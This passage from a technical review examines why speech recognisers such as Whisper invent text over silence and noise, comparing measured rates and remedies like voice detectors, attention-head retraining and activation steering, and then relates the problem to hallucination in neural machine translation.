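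The no-speech probability often fails as well. Aparin and colleagues found that it was unexpectedly low for many recordings without speech, while the average log-probability of the invented text was high. Some installations don't have the filter. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no setting for either threshold.

### Why rates for one model range from 40% to 99.97%

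*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city sounds of up to four seconds each. The model produced text for all but two or three of them. It produced text much less often in the test by Barański and colleagues. The table compares several results for large-v3.

| Test | Recordings | What counts as a failure | Whisper's filter | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
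| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 sounds, mostly AudioSet | Words or numbers | On | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room noise | Words | Apparently off | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room noise | Any output | Apparently off | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 sounds from FSD50K | Words | Apparently off | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Sounds from FSD50K | Passing the filter | On | 73.6% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Passing the filter | On | 95–96% |
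| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Any output | Apparently off | 99.97% |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a failure. In Zolkepli's tests, OpenAI's large-v2, large-v3 and turbo versions all wrote something for every clip of room noise, music or other sound. Counting only words lowers the rate for large-v3 to between 62% and 97%, depending on the type of sound. The paper attributes more than tenfold differences between published rates for the same audio to the choice of what to count. But in its own counts for OpenAI's models, that choice changes rates by a factor of 1.7 at most.

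The filter's effect depends on the recordings. On UrbanSound8K it would remove only four or five percentage points, judging by the difference between the last two rows. On FSD50K, a library of everyday sounds, about a quarter of the clips fail it. Aparin and colleagues also tested WHAM!, a collection of background noise, where 92.0% of clips passed. A larger model is not always better at this. Whisper's small version, with about a sixth as many parameters as large-v3, had lower rates on UrbanSound8K and WHAM! (both 67%) but a higher rate on FSD50K (81%).

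These two factors do not fully explain the 40.3%. If the filter and the words-only count worked independently on FSD50K, they would bring the rate down to about 66%. The rest of the gap may come from the recordings, which were mostly from AudioSet, or from the decoding settings. OpenAI's software has Whisper produce timestamps by default, which lets the decoder stop without writing any words. The most common phrase also varies between tests. Wang and colleagues got "so" for 55.2% of the city sounds, but it made up only 3.8% of the outputs in the larger test.

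Rates of a few per cent or less usually come from collections that consist mostly of speech. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and counted a clip if Whisper wrote the same token at least six times in a row, or wrote words where a voice activity detector found no speech. The count included 54.70% of AudioSet clips, 2.94% of clips from meetings with distant microphones, and 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube audio. It included only one clip from the cleanest collection of read speech.

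GigaSpeech's creators cut its audio to the stretches that contain speech, and Zolkepli argues that this hides the failures. This is plausible, but AudioSet is a library of sounds, so far more of its clips would lack speech even if GigaSpeech had not been cut. These percentages mainly measure how often a collection contains the kind of audio that makes Whisper invent text, so the 1.4% from the AphasiaBank interviews is compatible with the rates in the table.

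The paper also reports that all three OpenAI versions wrote words for nearly all of 4,421 voice-free clips. But most of these clips were included because large-v3 had failed on them, so only the results for the other two versions are informative.

### Recognisers with a blank symbol

Wang and colleagues also ran Conformer-CTC-Large, a speech recogniser from NVIDIA, on UrbanSound8K. It produced text for 13.52% of the clips, while Whisper did so for 99.97%.

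CTC stands for *connectionist temporal classification*. A CTC recogniser divides a recording into short steps, of 40 milliseconds in this model. At each step it chooses either a piece of text or a *blank symbol*, which means that no text belongs there. It then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks. With "_" for the blank, the sequence

c c _ a a _ t t

becomes "cat". The probability of a whole sequence of symbols s, given a recording x, is

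p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x) × p(s₃ | x) × …

Unlike Whisper's formula, this one has no earlier symbols after the bar, so choosing "thank" at one step does not make "you" more likely at the next. The encoder can still learn some language patterns because it processes the whole recording, but there is no separate decoder to continue a phrase.

For a silent recording, the correct output is a blank at every step. Ordinary speech also gives the recogniser plenty of practice at producing blanks, because ten seconds of talking has 250 steps but perhaps only a few dozen pieces of text. Whisper learns about silence as a separate case only from thirty-second segments with no speech at all. A four-second clip has about a hundred steps, and text at any one of them counts as a failure. If errors at different steps were independent, a failure rate of 13.52% would mean a wrong symbol at only about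 one step in 700.

This comparison does not prove that the blank symbol makes the difference, because the two recognisers also had different training data. NVIDIA trained its model mainly on established speech collections, such as audiobooks, telephone calls and parliamentary debates, which probably contained few or no subtitle credits over closing music. NVIDIA's model is also less than a tenth of Whisper's size. A fair test would train both designs on the same recordings.

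In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied what such recognisers write when something disrupts the path from sound to text. They used the same CTC model and a similar NVIDIA model called a *transducer*. A transducer also has a blank symbol, but it adds a small network that processes the text written so far. The researchers kept the audio but skipped the last of the encoder's 17 or 18 processing blocks, so the output stage received unfinished activations. In another test, they replaced the output of the transducer's small text network with an average over several recordings.

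Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then classified 354 of the resulting transcripts. None was fluent text on an unrelated subject. With the last block missing, 87% of the CTC transcripts were garbled, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter". The transducer got stuck in a loop 98% of the time.

The figure of 0 in 354 is weaker evidence than it seems. It includes 120 control transcripts, for which the researchers skipped a middle block, and nearly all of these stayed on topic. So did some of the transcripts from the averaging test. Only about 200 transcripts were unrelated to the speech. With no fluent inventions among those 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

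These recognisers can also invent fluent text without any interference. Among the unmodified transcripts it checked, Gemini found one case from the CTC model and ten from the transducer. In one case, a remark about birds that still look like dinosaurs became "other things about her that look like a diamond sword". Such cases were rare in tests on about 10,000 speech recordings, many of them distorted.

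The results suggest that losing the connection to the audio causes the error, while the part of the model that produces the text determines the error's form. The CTC model has no decoder that continues its own text, and it mostly produced fragments. The transducer has a small one and produced loops. Whisper's decoder can use all of its earlier words, and it often produces whole sentences. But Sayed and colleagues did not vary the strength of the decoder or include Whisper, so this pattern is only suggestive. Skipping a block also gives the output stage activations unlike any in its training, whereas Whisper's training data contained silence, sometimes with a caption attached.

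Even a small decoder can invent text. Whisper's turbo version has four decoder layers instead of the 32 in large-v3, yet in Zolkepli's tests it wrote words almost as often, for 59.5% of the room noise, 96.7% of the music and 80.7% of the other sounds. A decoder that can continue a phrase and has learned which phrases go with silence seems to be enough. The encoder also contributes, since researchers have reduced the invented text by changing either the encoder or the decoder.

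The decoder's use of context also helps with real speech. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the sound of individual words with silence and measured how much less probable the correct word became. For about 36% of the single words that Whisper had transcribed correctly, the probability fell by no more than half. The averages for the six models they tested ranged from 33% to 49%. Among the fifth of words that depended least on their own sound, roughly 80% still appeared in the transcript without it. The models may have inferred these words partly from nearby audio rather than from text alone. The study found no clear link between this reliance on context and the word error rate. A recogniser with a weaker decoder might invent less text during silence, but it could also miss words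 that a cough or a passing car drowns out.

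## Attempts to make Whisper stay silent

The simplest ways to stop Whisper from inventing text change only the input audio or the output transcript. Other methods alter the model's activations while it runs, and the most thorough retrain it. Nearly all of them reduce the text Whisper invents from noise, but they differ widely in how much real speech they lose.

### Cutting out the silence first

Barański and colleagues also compared several remedies on speech with added sounds. They again counted a transcript as a failure if it contained a loop or a phrase from their list of known hallucinations.

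| Remedy | Transcripts with a detected failure | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skipping silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC voice activity detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice activity detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Without a remedy, the word error rate exceeded 100%, presumably because a single loop can add hundreds of words. The researchers cut out every stretch in which the Silero detector found no speech, joined the remaining pieces and gave the result to Whisper. This almost eliminated the detected failures. WebRTC, another popular detector, helped much less.

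Wang and colleagues give a far less flattering figure for Silero. They report that it correctly classifies only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, which means that it finds speech in about four of every ten clips of noise. Both results can be right, because a clip counts as wrong if the detector finds speech anywhere in it. Suppose a detector wrongly finds speech in 5% of half-second stretches of noise, and that these errors are independent. A five-second clip has ten such stretches, so the chance of at least one error is

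1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

This detector would misjudge 40% of the clips but still remove 95% of the noise. Removing most of the noise prevents most failures, because Whisper fails far more often when the added sound is long.

The two tests also count different things. Noise that gets past the detector counts as a failure only if Whisper then writes a loop or a listed phrase, and "thank you" is not on the list, so the 0.2% is probably too low. The word error rate of 8.0% includes every kind of mistake. Whisper had transcribed the original recordings correctly, so these errors must come from the added sound or from speech that the detector removed.

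Detectors also work well on recordings with no speech. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the detector from WhisperX, a transcription program built around Whisper, lowered the average share of noise clips with invented text from 47.2% to 5.2%. It did not cause Whisper to reject any of the 5,559 clips of read speech in the same test.

Faint speech is much harder for a detector. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) recorded one person dictating 16 messages in a whisper. Whisper's word error rate was 10.1% in an installation where Silero only chose where to cut the audio, and 51.4% in another where Silero also deleted whatever it classified as silence. Another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, missed 32% of the whispered words at first and 6% after the researchers relaxed its speech detector. In the AphasiaBank study, a detector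 sometimes classified speakers' faint speech as non-vocal, so using a detector could keep invented sentences out of their transcripts but also delete some of what they said.

A detector can't help when a recogniser invents words while someone is talking. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) collected 3,611 clips of speech from companies' earnings calls on which seven recognisers disagreed strongly. Annotators found invented text from all seven, ranging from 21.4% of clips for CrisperWhisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers selected difficult clips. The paper notes that earlier studies tested their remedies only on non-speech audio or artificially corrupted speech, so their results may not carry over to clips like these.

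### Deleting stock phrases and adjusting the decoder

The phrase filter in the table removes loops, then searches the transcript for listed phrases. Barański and colleagues listed a phrase if Whisper had written it more than four times over non-speech audio and a separate language model rated it improbable in ordinary English. "Thanks for watching" met both conditions. "Thank you" was too common in English to qualify, and deleting it everywhere would remove many real thanks. Before deleting a listed phrase, the researchers checked whether the sounds in the recording matched it.

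The filter's failure rate is 0.0% almost by definition, because it deletes the same loops and phrases that count as failures. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* reports a stricter test, in which researchers built a list from 1,200 noise clips and counted any text that remained after filtering. The list lowered the share of clips with text from 44.3% to 38.8% on other ESC-50 clips, and from 76.1% to only 75.4% on UrbanSound8K.

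A longer list catches more invented phrases but also risks removing more real speech. Zolkepli combined four public lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. An entry exactly matched 53.6% of the texts that large-v3 produced for clips without voices. Entries also matched roughly 18% to 22% of the texts that Whisper versions produced for clips with speech from the same collection, and some of those phrases were probably actually spoken. A long list is therefore safer to use after a detector has found that nobody is speaking.

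Changing the decoding settings helps less. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. When Barański and colleagues kept five candidates instead of one (greedy decoding), the failure rate rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. Their figures imply that loops stayed at about 15% of transcripts while listed phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. Beam search can keep a stock phrase that greedy decoding would drop because another first word is slightly more likely, and then choose it because its predictable later words make the whole phrase the most probable.

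Another option is to lower the no-speech probability at which the software discards a transcript. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts*, lowering this threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 barely helped large-v3, whose average hallucination rate on noise fell from 47.2% to 46.0%. For Whisper's medium version, lowering it to 0.4 cut the rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, while false rejections of speech rose only from 0.14% to 0.80%. The paper's procedure discards text whenever the no-speech probability is high, but OpenAI's software also requires a low average log-probability, so the same change would probably achieve less there.

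### Masking and retraining attention heads

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the invented text in large-v3's decoder. Each of the decoder's 32 layers has 20 attention heads that use the tokens already written. The researchers *masked* heads, blocking their output, and ran the model on the city sounds of UrbanSound8K. They masked heads by number, so masking head 1 blocked the output of head 1 in every layer.

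Masking head 1 lowered the share of clips with text by more than 30 percentage points. Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it from 99.97% to 24.10%, and the paper concludes that three heads account for over 75% of the cases of invented text. But each number refers to one head in each of 32 layers, so the experiment masked 96 heads. Nothing in the architecture links heads that share a number, so the result does not show that they have a common function. The effects also did not simply add up, since masking head 0 as well raised the share to 28.91%.

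Because masking also harmed transcription of real speech, the team tried retraining only the 96 heads, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. They named the version trained for five passes through the data Calm-Whisper. The table shows its results and those of a run that retrained the whole decoder. The word error rates are for LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings with a clean part and a harder part.

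| Version of large-v3 | City sounds with text | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 96 heads masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 96 heads retrained, three passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| 96 heads retrained, five passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained, three passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining the whole decoder made the model almost perfectly silent on noise but useless for transcribing speech. Its word error rate was exactly 100%, the same as that of a model that never writes anything. The correct transcript for every training example was empty. Keeping most of the weights fixed slowed the loss of accuracy, but the word error rate began to climb more steeply after five or six passes through the training data, so the method depends on stopping training in time.

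Calm-Whisper's 15.51% may also be optimistic, because the researchers used the same city sounds to help choose the heads and the number of passes as they used for the final test. They measured the effect on transcription accuracy only on read English, which is among the easiest speech to transcribe.

### Steering the activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations without changing its weights, as Aparin and colleagues did in Whisper's encoder. In large-v3, each encoder activation is a list of 1,280 numbers, and each number may reflect several unrelated properties of the sound. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites this list as 10,240 features, with only 50 active at a time, and then rebuilds the original list from them. The aim is for each feature to represent one recognisable property.

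The researchers trained a classifier to separate noise recordings that passed Whisper's silence filter from those that did not. They picked the ten features with the most influence on the classifier and shifted each one away from the side associated with invented text:

new value = old value ± α × the feature's average value

α sets the strength of the change. With α = 3.5 in two encoder layers, the share of noise recordings that passed the filter fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. A simpler method, which adds the average difference between the two groups to the activations, lowered it only to 82.37%.

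The word error rate on clean audiobook speech rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and on the harder part from 4.02% to 7.58%. The damage was far greater for Chinese, where the character error rate on FLEURS, a collection of read sentences in many languages, rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. Steering only the last encoder layer gave nearly the same benefit (29.03%) with less damage to English, but the Chinese error rate was still 42.87%. Some of the damage came from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Passing activations through it without steering raised the Chinese error rate to 19.09% on average across layers. The researchers suggest this was because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech.

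*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* describes a similar intervention in the decoder. The researchers took noise clips for which Whisper invented text and noise clips that it correctly left empty, and subtracted the activations of one group from those of the other. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the directions in which the groups differed most. For large-v3 they kept four directions in layer 28. While Whisper runs, the method removes the part of each activation h that lies along them:

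h′ = h − (part of h along the four directions)

The projection usually raises the no-speech probability of a noise clip above 0.6, so the software discards the text. The *always-on* version changes every segment. The *gated* version first runs Whisper normally, then runs it again with the projection only if the no-speech probability was at least 0.05. Most clear speech scores close to zero, so the gated version leaves it unchanged.

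### What the gate saves and what it costs

On the data that the researchers used to choose their settings, large-v3 invented text for 41.92% of noise clips, and gated projection lowered this to 8.2%. The gated version rejected 1.85% of speech clips, and the always-on version 9.69%. Suppose that a set of recordings has 1,000 segments, of which 100 are silent and 900 contain speech, and that the same rates apply:

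inventions without projection: 100 × 0.4192 ≈ 42

inventions with gated projection: 100 × 0.082 ≈ 8

real segments lost with gated projection: 900 × 0.0185 ≈ 17

real segments lost with always-on projection: 900 × 0.0969 ≈ 87

Gated projection prevents 34 invented transcripts but loses 17 segments of real speech. Always-on projection would leave about two invented transcripts, judging by its 1.5% rate on other ESC-50 clips. Removing the gate therefore prevents about six more invented transcripts but loses 70 more segments of speech.

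The result depends on the share of silent segments, s. If losing a real segment is exactly as bad as inventing one, and Whisper loses no speech without projection, the gated version is worth using when

s × (0.4192 − 0.082) > (1 − s) × 0.0185

This holds when more than about 5% of segments are silent. By the same reasoning, always-on projection is better than the gated version only when more than about half are silent. The two errors are rarely equally bad, though. The researchers suggest keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for a person to check, so that a false rejection takes up that person's time but doesn't remove words from the transcript.

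On new noise, the gated version also lowered the rate for UrbanSound8K from 76.08% to 2.74%. On new speech, it rejected 2.86% of clean clips and 1.40% of harder ones, but with Whisper's medium version it rejected 9.97% of the harder clips. The WhisperX detector left slightly more invented text on average (5.2% against 4.1% for gated projection with large-v3) and rejected no speech in this test. On this evidence, the detector is the better choice for clearly audible speech. Gated projection may be useful where installing a second model is difficult, although it often has to run Whisper twice.

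### Training on noise and on spoken stock phrases

Zolkepli argues that training on noise with empty transcripts teaches a model to suppress text, but not to tell silence from speech. One of his examples is a Malay version of Whisper turbo from the company Mesolitica, whose training data included many non-speech recordings. It wrote words for only 9.3% of voice-free sounds from the FSD50K dataset, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But when synthetic voices spoke Whisper's stock phrases, the Malay version transcribed only 41.1% of them correctly, compared with 68.0% for the original. It also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips of a repeated word or phrase.

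This comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. The stock phrases were in 83 languages, and specialising in Malay may by itself have made the model less accurate in the others. Mesolitica's other Malay version, based on large-v2, transcribed even fewer of the phrases (31.3%) but still wrote words for 76.0% of the sounds.

For a more controlled test, Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same settings and used noise, music and some Malay speech, but one also used 22,845 synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, labelled with the correct words. That run therefore trained the model to write "thank you for watching" when a voice said it and to leave it out when there was only music. Most runs trained *adapters*, small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model.

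Adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of voice-free clips for which Whisper produced words in 31 of the 33 pairs, by a median of 11.8 percentage points. It also raised the share of spoken phrases transcribed correctly in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points. The table shows two of the pairs. The stronger setting had larger adapters.

| Version of large-v3 | Voice-free clips with words | Spoken phrases correct | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, 58 languages |
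|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Moderate setting, no spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Moderate setting, with spoken phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Stronger setting, no spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Stronger setting, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The last row is the version that Zolkepli calls the best. It also wrote words for only one of the 42 clips of room noise, down from 26. The matching version without the spoken phrases wrote words for fewer of the voice-free clips, but it missed half of the spoken phrases. Zolkepli also reports that the spoken phrases reduced invented text in all 30 pairs that kept the English word error rate at or below 4.0%, which he calls the only range anybody would use in practice. His best version is just outside that range. The versions inside it wrote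 words for at least 61.1% of the voice-free clips.

The results support the idea that a model needs examples of both kinds. Each run used 16,000 clips. About 12,300 had empty transcripts in the runs without the spoken phrases, and about 7,500 did in the runs with them. But the models trained on fewer empty transcripts usually wrote less over noise, which is hard to explain if training only raises or lowers a model's overall tendency to write.

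Whether the recordings had to contain the stock phrases is less clear. They also added speech in dozens of languages to training data in which the only ordinary speech was Malay. Ordinary sentences in the same languages might have helped just as much, but Zolkepli did not test this. The phrase test also used the same phrase list and synthetic voices as the training data, so some improvement there was to be expected. On FLEURS, a more independent test, every retrained version, with or without the spoken phrases, did worse than the original. The English word error rate barely changed in most runs, so checking it alone would have missed this loss.

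Zolkepli's results also conflict with Calm-Whisper's on which parts of the model to change. In Zolkepli's runs with spoken phrases, adapters that changed only attention left words on at least 76% of voice-free clips. Adapters that also changed the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, did better in all 15 comparisons. Calm-Whisper changed only attention heads and left words on 15.51% of clips, though with different training data and an easier set of sounds. Changes to the encoder also work, so the invented text probably does not come from any single part of Whisper.

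### How other models can inherit the fault

Fixing Whisper itself matters partly because developers use it to train other models. In this kind of *distillation*, they run Whisper on untranscribed recordings and train a new model, the *student*, to reproduce its output. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese model Kotoba-Whisper are both such students. NVIDIA used Whisper's transcripts to build Granary, a collection of speech in 25 languages, then trained its recognisers Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 on it.

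In the earlier example, 45 of the 100 silent clips had the transcript "thank you", but a model trained on them wrote it for all 100 because greedy decoding picked the most probable answer. If a developer used those outputs as training labels, the share of silent clips labelled "thank you" would rise from 45% to 100%, and the student model would learn to always transcribe silence that way.

Developers therefore filter invented text out of Whisper's transcripts before training a student model on them. This removes the false labels, but also the silent clips they were attached to. The student then sees almost no recordings whose correct transcript is empty, so its training doesn't teach it to output nothing. Zolkepli concludes that the student still behaves as Whisper does on silence. This is likely if the student starts from a copy of Whisper's weights. If it starts from scratch, the filtered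 data don't determine how it behaves on silence, and it may behave differently from Whisper.

Zolkepli did not test any of these distilled models, and some evidence points the other way. Wang and colleagues note that Distil-Whisper's developers found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings. NVIDIA added non-speech audio to Canary-1B-v2's training data to reduce the problem. The *HALAS* study found that earlier Canary and Parakeet models share many invented phrases with Whisper. But these include "okay", "question" and "ahead", which are common in earnings calls, so the overlap is weak evidence that the models inherited the phrases from Whisper.

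### OpenAI's newer transcription models

OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027, according to its *Speech to text* guide. The open version remains popular, with about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month by Zolkepli's count. OpenAI said in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that reinforcement learning had reduced hallucination in Whisper's first replacement, gpt-4o-transcribe, but gave no rate. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike ordinary training, it does not push the model to match the proportions in its data, so it could in principle teach a recogniser to output nothing for silence even if many captions read "thank you".

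*Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) gave the first comparison. In an internal OpenAI test with background noise and stretches of silence, the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models. For every 100 hallucinations by Whisper v2, the new model would produce about 10 and the earlier GPT-4o models about 33. The announcement did not include Whisper's hallucination rate in this test or the amount of real speech each model missed, so the improvement could have come partly from the new model outputting text less readily.

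*NIM4-ASR* (2026), which is not from OpenAI, offers a little evidence on reinforcement learning. Its recogniser, which is built on a language model, invented text for 0.003% of clips in Mandarin tests before reinforcement learning and 0.002% after it. Three other recognisers did so for 0.018% to 0.030% of clips. All these rates are tiny because the tests consist of speech, so they are weak evidence of how the recognisers handle silence.

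In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Transcribe for finished recordings and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live audio. Its announcement, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, gives error rates for speech but none for text invented during silence. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports a word error rate of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe, higher than those of models from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral, but gives no separate figure for silence. Some evidence suggests that GPT-Live-Transcribe does not simply ignore faint sounds. In whispered dictations recorded by Mansoor and colleagues, it left out only 1% of the words, compared with 26% to 28% for services from Zoom and AssemblyAI.

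The new models introduce another way for unspoken words to enter a transcript. Users can supply keywords that the recording is likely to contain, such as the names of medicines. This makes those words more probable before the model has processed any sound, which helps when a speaker mumbles one of them but could also lead the model to write a medicine that nobody mentioned. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) calls this "keyword hallucination" and advises developers to test for it and to check how their software handles empty audio.

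## Text models given almost nothing to work on

Machine translation had this problem years before Whisper existed. In July 2018, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" into Google Translate 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a garbled prophecy about the Doomsday Clock, "the end times and Jesus' return". Strings of the syllable "ag", entered as Somali, became phrases about cubits and the "sons of Gershon". Reddit users had noticed the pattern in the preceding weeks, according to Kelleher's *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (2018).

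Google's spokesperson replied that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, which does not explain why the output was mostly readable English. Alexander Rush, a Harvard researcher, told Motherboard that these systems learn to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs", so a very strange input gets a fluent translation unrelated to it. Sean Colbath, who worked on translation at BBN Technologies, suggested that Google had trained on the Bible, which exists in many languages that have little other translated text.

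Google declined to say whether it used religious texts, but the training data very probably included biblical text, because "sons of Gershon" is about as specific as the subtitle credits that Whisper writes over silence. The phrase does not show how much of the Somali or Maori data was biblical.

### How a translator loses its source

A neural translator is built much like Whisper, except that its encoder processes a source sentence instead of a recording.

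In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found that translations "completely untethered from the source material" were easy to produce in many common designs. According to a blog summary of the study, anwarvic's *Hallucination*, the researchers took sentences that a small version of Google's translator handled well, added one word, and checked whether the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. They could get such a translation for 73% of test sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. They had hundreds of words to try on each sentence, so one random addition would have this effect much less often.

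A small change to the input is far more likely to produce an unrelated translation for some sentences than for others. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained ten small translation models on different random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. They then compared how well the models translated a sentence when it had been in their training data and when it had not. A large difference suggests that the models had memorised the sentence instead of learning to translate others like it. Adding common words to the front of the sentence, one at a time, produced at least one unrelated translation for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but for only 1 of 100 others. When they counted only exact matches as evidence of memorisation, the gap shrank to 8 against 4.

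Translation models can also fail on unaltered sentences. One of Raunak's models translated a German sentence about rigorous inspections as a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Raunak's paper calls such fluent, unrelated text *detached*. It calls repetitive text *oscillatory*, as when a sentence about 30 million pizzas became a circular remark about the United States.

To find out what causes these failures, the researchers added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data in several patterns. They tested each resulting model on 21 sentences.

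| Mismatched pairs added | Failure counted | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any unrelated output | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Different sources, different translations | Any unrelated output | 7 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Different sources, same few translations | Any unrelated output | 9 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Same few sources, different translations | Repetitive output | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

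When the training data repeated a few translations with many different sources, the model learned those translations as stock phrases. Ten of its eleven failures were exact copies of a translation in the training data, even though the test sentences were not in that data. When the training data repeated a few sources with a different translation each time, the model mostly produced loops. This last test used sources from the training data, so its counts can't be compared directly with the others. The standard quality score on ordinary sentences changed by at most 0.4 points in any of these models, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

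The parallel with Whisper is close but imperfect. When a subtitle credit recurs over different closing music, many sources share the same text, and Whisper does learn such credits as stock phrases. Digital silence paired with all sorts of captions would be a single source with many texts, which should lead to loops. But in tests by Barański and colleagues, added silence led mostly to stock phrases and added noise mostly to loops. Perhaps the captions paired with silence were few and repetitive.

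Bad training pairs explain what a translator writes when it loses its source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured the loss itself in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method starts from the score of the word the model is about to write and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among everything that contributed to it. For each new word, the shares add up to one:

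share from the source + share from the translation so far = 1

The first word of a translation depends entirely on the source text. As the translation grows, each new word depends less on the source and more on what the model has already written. The source's influence drops sharply at the end token, so the decision to stop depends much more on the model's own text than other choices do.

The researchers then made the model continue from the beginning of an unrelated sentence. Even one unrelated word caused a large drop in the source's share at every later position. A likely reason is *exposure bias*. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier words, which agree with the source, so it can safely rely on them. In use, it receives its own earlier words, and if one is wrong, the next word partly follows from the mistake and the text moves further from the source with each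 step.

Several changes to training support this account. When the team replaced 10% of the earlier words in the training translations with random ones, the model relied more on the source. Replacing words in the source sentences had the opposite effect. Training on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, also generally increased the model's reliance on the source. This fits Colbath's observation that the strangest Google translations came from languages with little translated text.

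These experiments induced the failures artificially, though. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) objects that text produced after a random beginning is only a "pseudo-hallucination". *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) divided up the contributions differently and also found that a translator largely ignored its source when it hallucinated, but it too induced the hallucinations, by inserting an unknown-word token. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) proposed using the source's share to detect natural hallucinations. They note that the probability the model assigned to its translation had been more informative in such cases than earlier detection methods. A similar measure often fails for Whisper because it writes stock phrases with high confidence.

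Larger models hallucinate differently. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that small changes to the source could still make ChatGPT hallucinate, but never made it repeat itself in a loop, as conventional translators often do. Sampling another translation usually removed the hallucination, so ChatGPT must still have given a reasonable probability to translations that followed the source.

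### When the most probable translation is empty

By one measure, translation models strongly favor empty output over text, contrary to what one might expect of a model that ignores its source. Greedy decoding and beam search examine only a tiny fraction of the possible translations, so neither is sure to find the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that is sure to find it. Each added word lowers the probability of a text, so the program can abandon any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German.

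| Search method | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, ten candidates | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. The search methods that produced good translations did so because they failed to find this empty one.

Some arithmetic with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a good translation has 20 words, and the model gives each of them, and the end token after them, a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of

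0.7^21 ≈ 0.0006

Suppose also that the end token has a probability of only 0.001 as the first token. The empty translation consists of only that token, so its total probability is also 0.001, nearly twice that of the good translation. The non-empty translations share the other 99.9% of the probability, but there are so many of them that no single one reaches 0.001.

Whether this model returns an empty translation depends on the search method, not only on how probable that translation is. Exact search always returns it, although its probability is only 0.001. Greedy decoding never does, because it compares only first tokens, and the most probable one has a probability of 0.7. Beam search with ten candidates drops the empty translation at the first step unless the end token is among the ten most probable tokens. Sampling at temperature 1 returns it about once in a thousand attempts. In the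 earlier example of 100 silent clips, greedy decoding never returned an empty transcript, even though its probability was 0.40.

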